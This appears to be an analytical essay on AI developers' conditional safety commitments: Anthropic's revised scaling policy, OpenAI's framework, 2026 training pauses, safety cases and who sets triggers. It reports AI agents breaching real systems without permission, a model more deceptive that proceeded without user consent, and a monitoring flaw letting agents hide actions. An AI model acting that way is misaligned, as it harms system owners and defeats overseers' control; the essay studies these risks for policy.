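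Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes Anthropic's old rule as a binary trigger and the new system as a set of more flexible responses. A board member wrote that Anthropic no longer wanted to tie itself "to the mast". One executive argued that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic (2026) presented the revision as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The contents page of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists risk reports, external review and an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

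Critics saw Anthropic's loosening of its safety pledge as a retreat under commercial pressure, a reading stated in the title of AI Now Institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers*. Odysseus had himself tied to the mast because he knew he would want to steer towards the Sirens when he heard them. A promise to pause is similarly most useful when a company has strong commercial reasons not to, and competition was always likely to create those reasons.

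Revising commitments can be reasonable, though. An essay from the Carnegie Endowment (2024) compares early commitments to a minimum viable product, a first version that a company tries out and improves. It argues that this approach may be the best hope in a fast-moving industry, provided nobody mistakes it for the risk management of mature industries. A threshold written in 2023 could easily be wrong, and replacing a bad test with a better one keeps the promise to act on evidence of danger. Removing the pause, however, changes what happens when that evidence arrives. By July 2026 Anthropic had revised the policy four more times.

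OpenAI decided in advance that it may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. Under its framework, it must rigorously confirm what happened, judge that the overall risk won't meaningfully increase, admit the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer. These conditions are open to criticism, but people can at least read them before deciding how much to rely on OpenAI's promise.

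What a government should allow depends partly on how likely the developer is to keep such a promise. In the ten-year example, if the developer keeps a promise to act on the 80% test, the expected loss is 11.9 units. If the developer releases the technology whatever the test finds, the expected loss is 50. Restricting the technology for ten years has an expected loss of 19. Relying on the promise therefore has a lower expected loss than restriction only if there is at least an 81% chance that the developer will keep it.

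### The pauses of 2026

In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic accessed real computer systems without permission. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Anthropic then found evidence that its models had breached real systems during evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. In September, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

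Both companies stopped some of their work that year. Much of the work OpenAI stopped was reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for success. Anthropic delayed pretraining, the earlier and longer stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities from a large amount of data.

| Announced | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for deployment | Two weeks |
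| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | No end date given; on hold during smaller-scale training and tests |
| OpenAI, September | Training of its most capable models | Until October 1 |
| OpenAI, September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Canceled |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next frontier model | At least six weeks, until January |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons for the August measures: the break-in at Hugging Face and the preliminary evidence about Astra. OpenAI also stopped research in which its models could run code or use tools that reached the internet, then let individual tasks resume once they met stricter standards. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that these standards caused significant costs and delays.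 In mid-August, a significant number of Astra tasks were still paused, while others had met the standards and continued. According to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, OpenAI vice president Amelia Glaese said the affected teams had to wait for "as long as it takes" to meet the standards.

These pauses are evidence that safety promises can hold a company back, but they are weaker evidence that a trigger set in advance worked. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update its framework before any model reached the Critical level, but in August 2026 it was still rewriting the framework when Astra might already have reached that level. OpenAI classified Astra as Critical in *Path to Astra*, published in September, and began releasing the model within days. The 2025 rule would have halted development only until OpenAI had specified adequate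 safeguards, so whether the company followed the rule depends on whether its new controls were adequate, which OpenAI judged for itself.

Outsiders could check only part of it. METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, reported in October that a pilot review had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. Training had already resumed three weeks earlier.

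OpenAI pulled GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the product behaved. In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes went ahead with a task without asking the user's permission, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. OpenAI still hoped to train later models from the same base.

No incident or binding trigger prompted Anthropic's delay. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company wanted better security and alignment, meaning that a model reliably does what people intend, before training its next model. Smaller-scale research continued, and Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). The company had released two new frontier models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos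 5.2, earlier in November, according to *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026). Anthropic therefore held back some work nine months after dropping its pledge to pause. A company can evidently pause without having promised to, but outsiders can't predict when it will.

### Proof before training continues

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a different rule, under which developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases.

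Requiring a safety case moves the burden of proof. Under a capability trigger, training continues unless a test finds something alarming, whereas under a safety case requirement, training stops unless someone can show that continuing is safe enough. OpenAI was in effect proposing a rule for its own training runs that was closer to the law on medicines than to the old American law on chemicals.

OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that they would be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aircraft. Its guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. They recommend that developers avoid rewarding models for exploiting loopholes, contain models securely and monitor them with a system that can automatically pause a run. They also recommend that developers track whether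 a model recognizes that it is being tested and set a level of recognition that would block further work. Such a threshold would be a useful conditional commitment, because a test loses much of its value once the model can recognize it.

Mowshowitz doubted that the plan would be enough but thought that fully carrying it out would be a great improvement. In November, OpenAI announced in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. OpenAI's own staff carry out these reviews, and its Safety Advisory Group may examine them. Because OpenAI both bears the burden of proof and decides whether it has been met, the burden is less demanding than it would be with an outside judge.

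Buhl and colleagues discuss safety cases as a tool for government regulation as well as self-regulation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 30, 2026) set out five principles for legislation. Amodei still considered a full pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and because he thinks it can be built safely. Under his plan, companies would assess risks before training a model as well as before releasing it. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and the authorities could block training or use if capabilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards.

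Amodei also wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve its successors. Anthropic planned to try a 14-day wait, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

Hours later, OpenAI's leaders proposed that companies prove they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass a set level of capability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that they did not say how this would be enforced. Representative Greg Casar thought slowing down was not enough and called for a ban on AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Federal legislation had largely stalled, but Stanton's *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*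 (2026) expected that to change when Democrats took control of Congress in January.

### Who sets the trigger, and whether it fires in time

A developer that chooses its own thresholds, runs its own tests and interprets the results has an interest in the outcome. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, conceded much of this in September in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, writing that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" and calling for mandatory national requirements. Both companies took precautions in 2025 that their evidence did not strictly require, despite their self-interest. But those precautions allowed the product to go on sale, so they are a poor guide to what a company would do if the evidence required it to abandon a product. Outside testers with the power to block a release would be a better safeguard, though governments have their own interest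 in winning a technological race.

The measure behind the trigger may also be too coarse. OpenAI suggested basing its limits on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, together with other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements that come from letting a model reason step by step. A model could therefore become much more dangerous without crossing the limit. Outsiders also could not verify the figures OpenAI published. A coarse test leaves more cases undecided, so the rule for handling those cases matters more. If developers act only on proven danger, a coarse test will rarely trigger action, but if they act whenever they can't rule danger out, it will trigger action for many safe models.

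Anthropic's executive said the company abandoned a unilateral pause because its competitors would not wait. But a rival's release need not raise the threshold for holding back, because it can reduce both the harm that holding back prevents and the benefits that society loses. Suppose the rival's technology would cause 90% of the same harm or, if it is safe, provide 90% of the same benefits. Holding back then prevents only 100 of the 1,000 units of harm, but society also loses only 2 units of benefit instead of 20, so the threshold is still about 2%. It would rise to 17% only if the rival provided none of the benefits. The company itself loses much more than 2 units, because its customers go to the rival.

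The argument from competition therefore gives more support to the claim that pausing would hurt the company than to the claim that it would be bad for everyone. The argument is stronger if the rival is more reckless, or if a cautious company that falls behind loses its influence over the rest of the industry. Amodei relies partly on this influence, which he calls a "race to the top".

Shared triggers would reduce the problem. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* suggests that states agree in advance on what they will do if AI reaches dangerous capabilities, and argues that this would give them an interest in checking one another's compliance. A skeptical reader asked whether this meant racing to the point of danger and hoping to be able to stop there.

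That worry applies to every trigger that requires a dangerous capability to exist already. Suppose the 80% test raises an alarm in the ten-year example, but the safeguards take six months to build. Leaving the technology in free use until they are ready has an expected loss of about 15 units, compared with 0.7 for restricting it. OpenAI's framework addresses this by having the company start work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal decision.

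A trigger placed just before release would also have come too late to prevent the break-in at Hugging Face. Moving it to the start of a training run would help, but nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet, so the decision would depend on forecasts of what the model will be able to do. The earlier trigger would probably also stop more runs that would have been harmless.

### The values a commitment reveals

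Conditional commitments make some value judgements much easier to criticize. Anyone who reads OpenAI's framework can object that severe harm should start at hundreds of deaths instead of thousands, or that the company's own leaders should not make the final decision. People can also see which companies act when they can't rule out a danger and which wait for proof.

Companies usually don't state how they weigh the two errors against each other. "Sufficiently minimize" doesn't specify how much risk may remain, and "cannot rule out" could describe a 5% chance or a 40% chance. Without a stated probability, critics can't work out the weighting. A capability threshold doesn't solve this, because it doesn't specify how likely the harm is or how much the safeguards cost.

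Until a model reaches the High level, OpenAI's framework does not require the corresponding safeguards. One of its criteria for tracking a capability is that OpenAI can measure it. OpenAI puts some capabilities that fail this or another criterion, such as an AI system's ability to copy itself and resist being shut down, into a separate research category. It studies these and may respond to them, but they have no High or Critical threshold. A danger that nobody has learned to measure may therefore have no trigger, and development continues by default.
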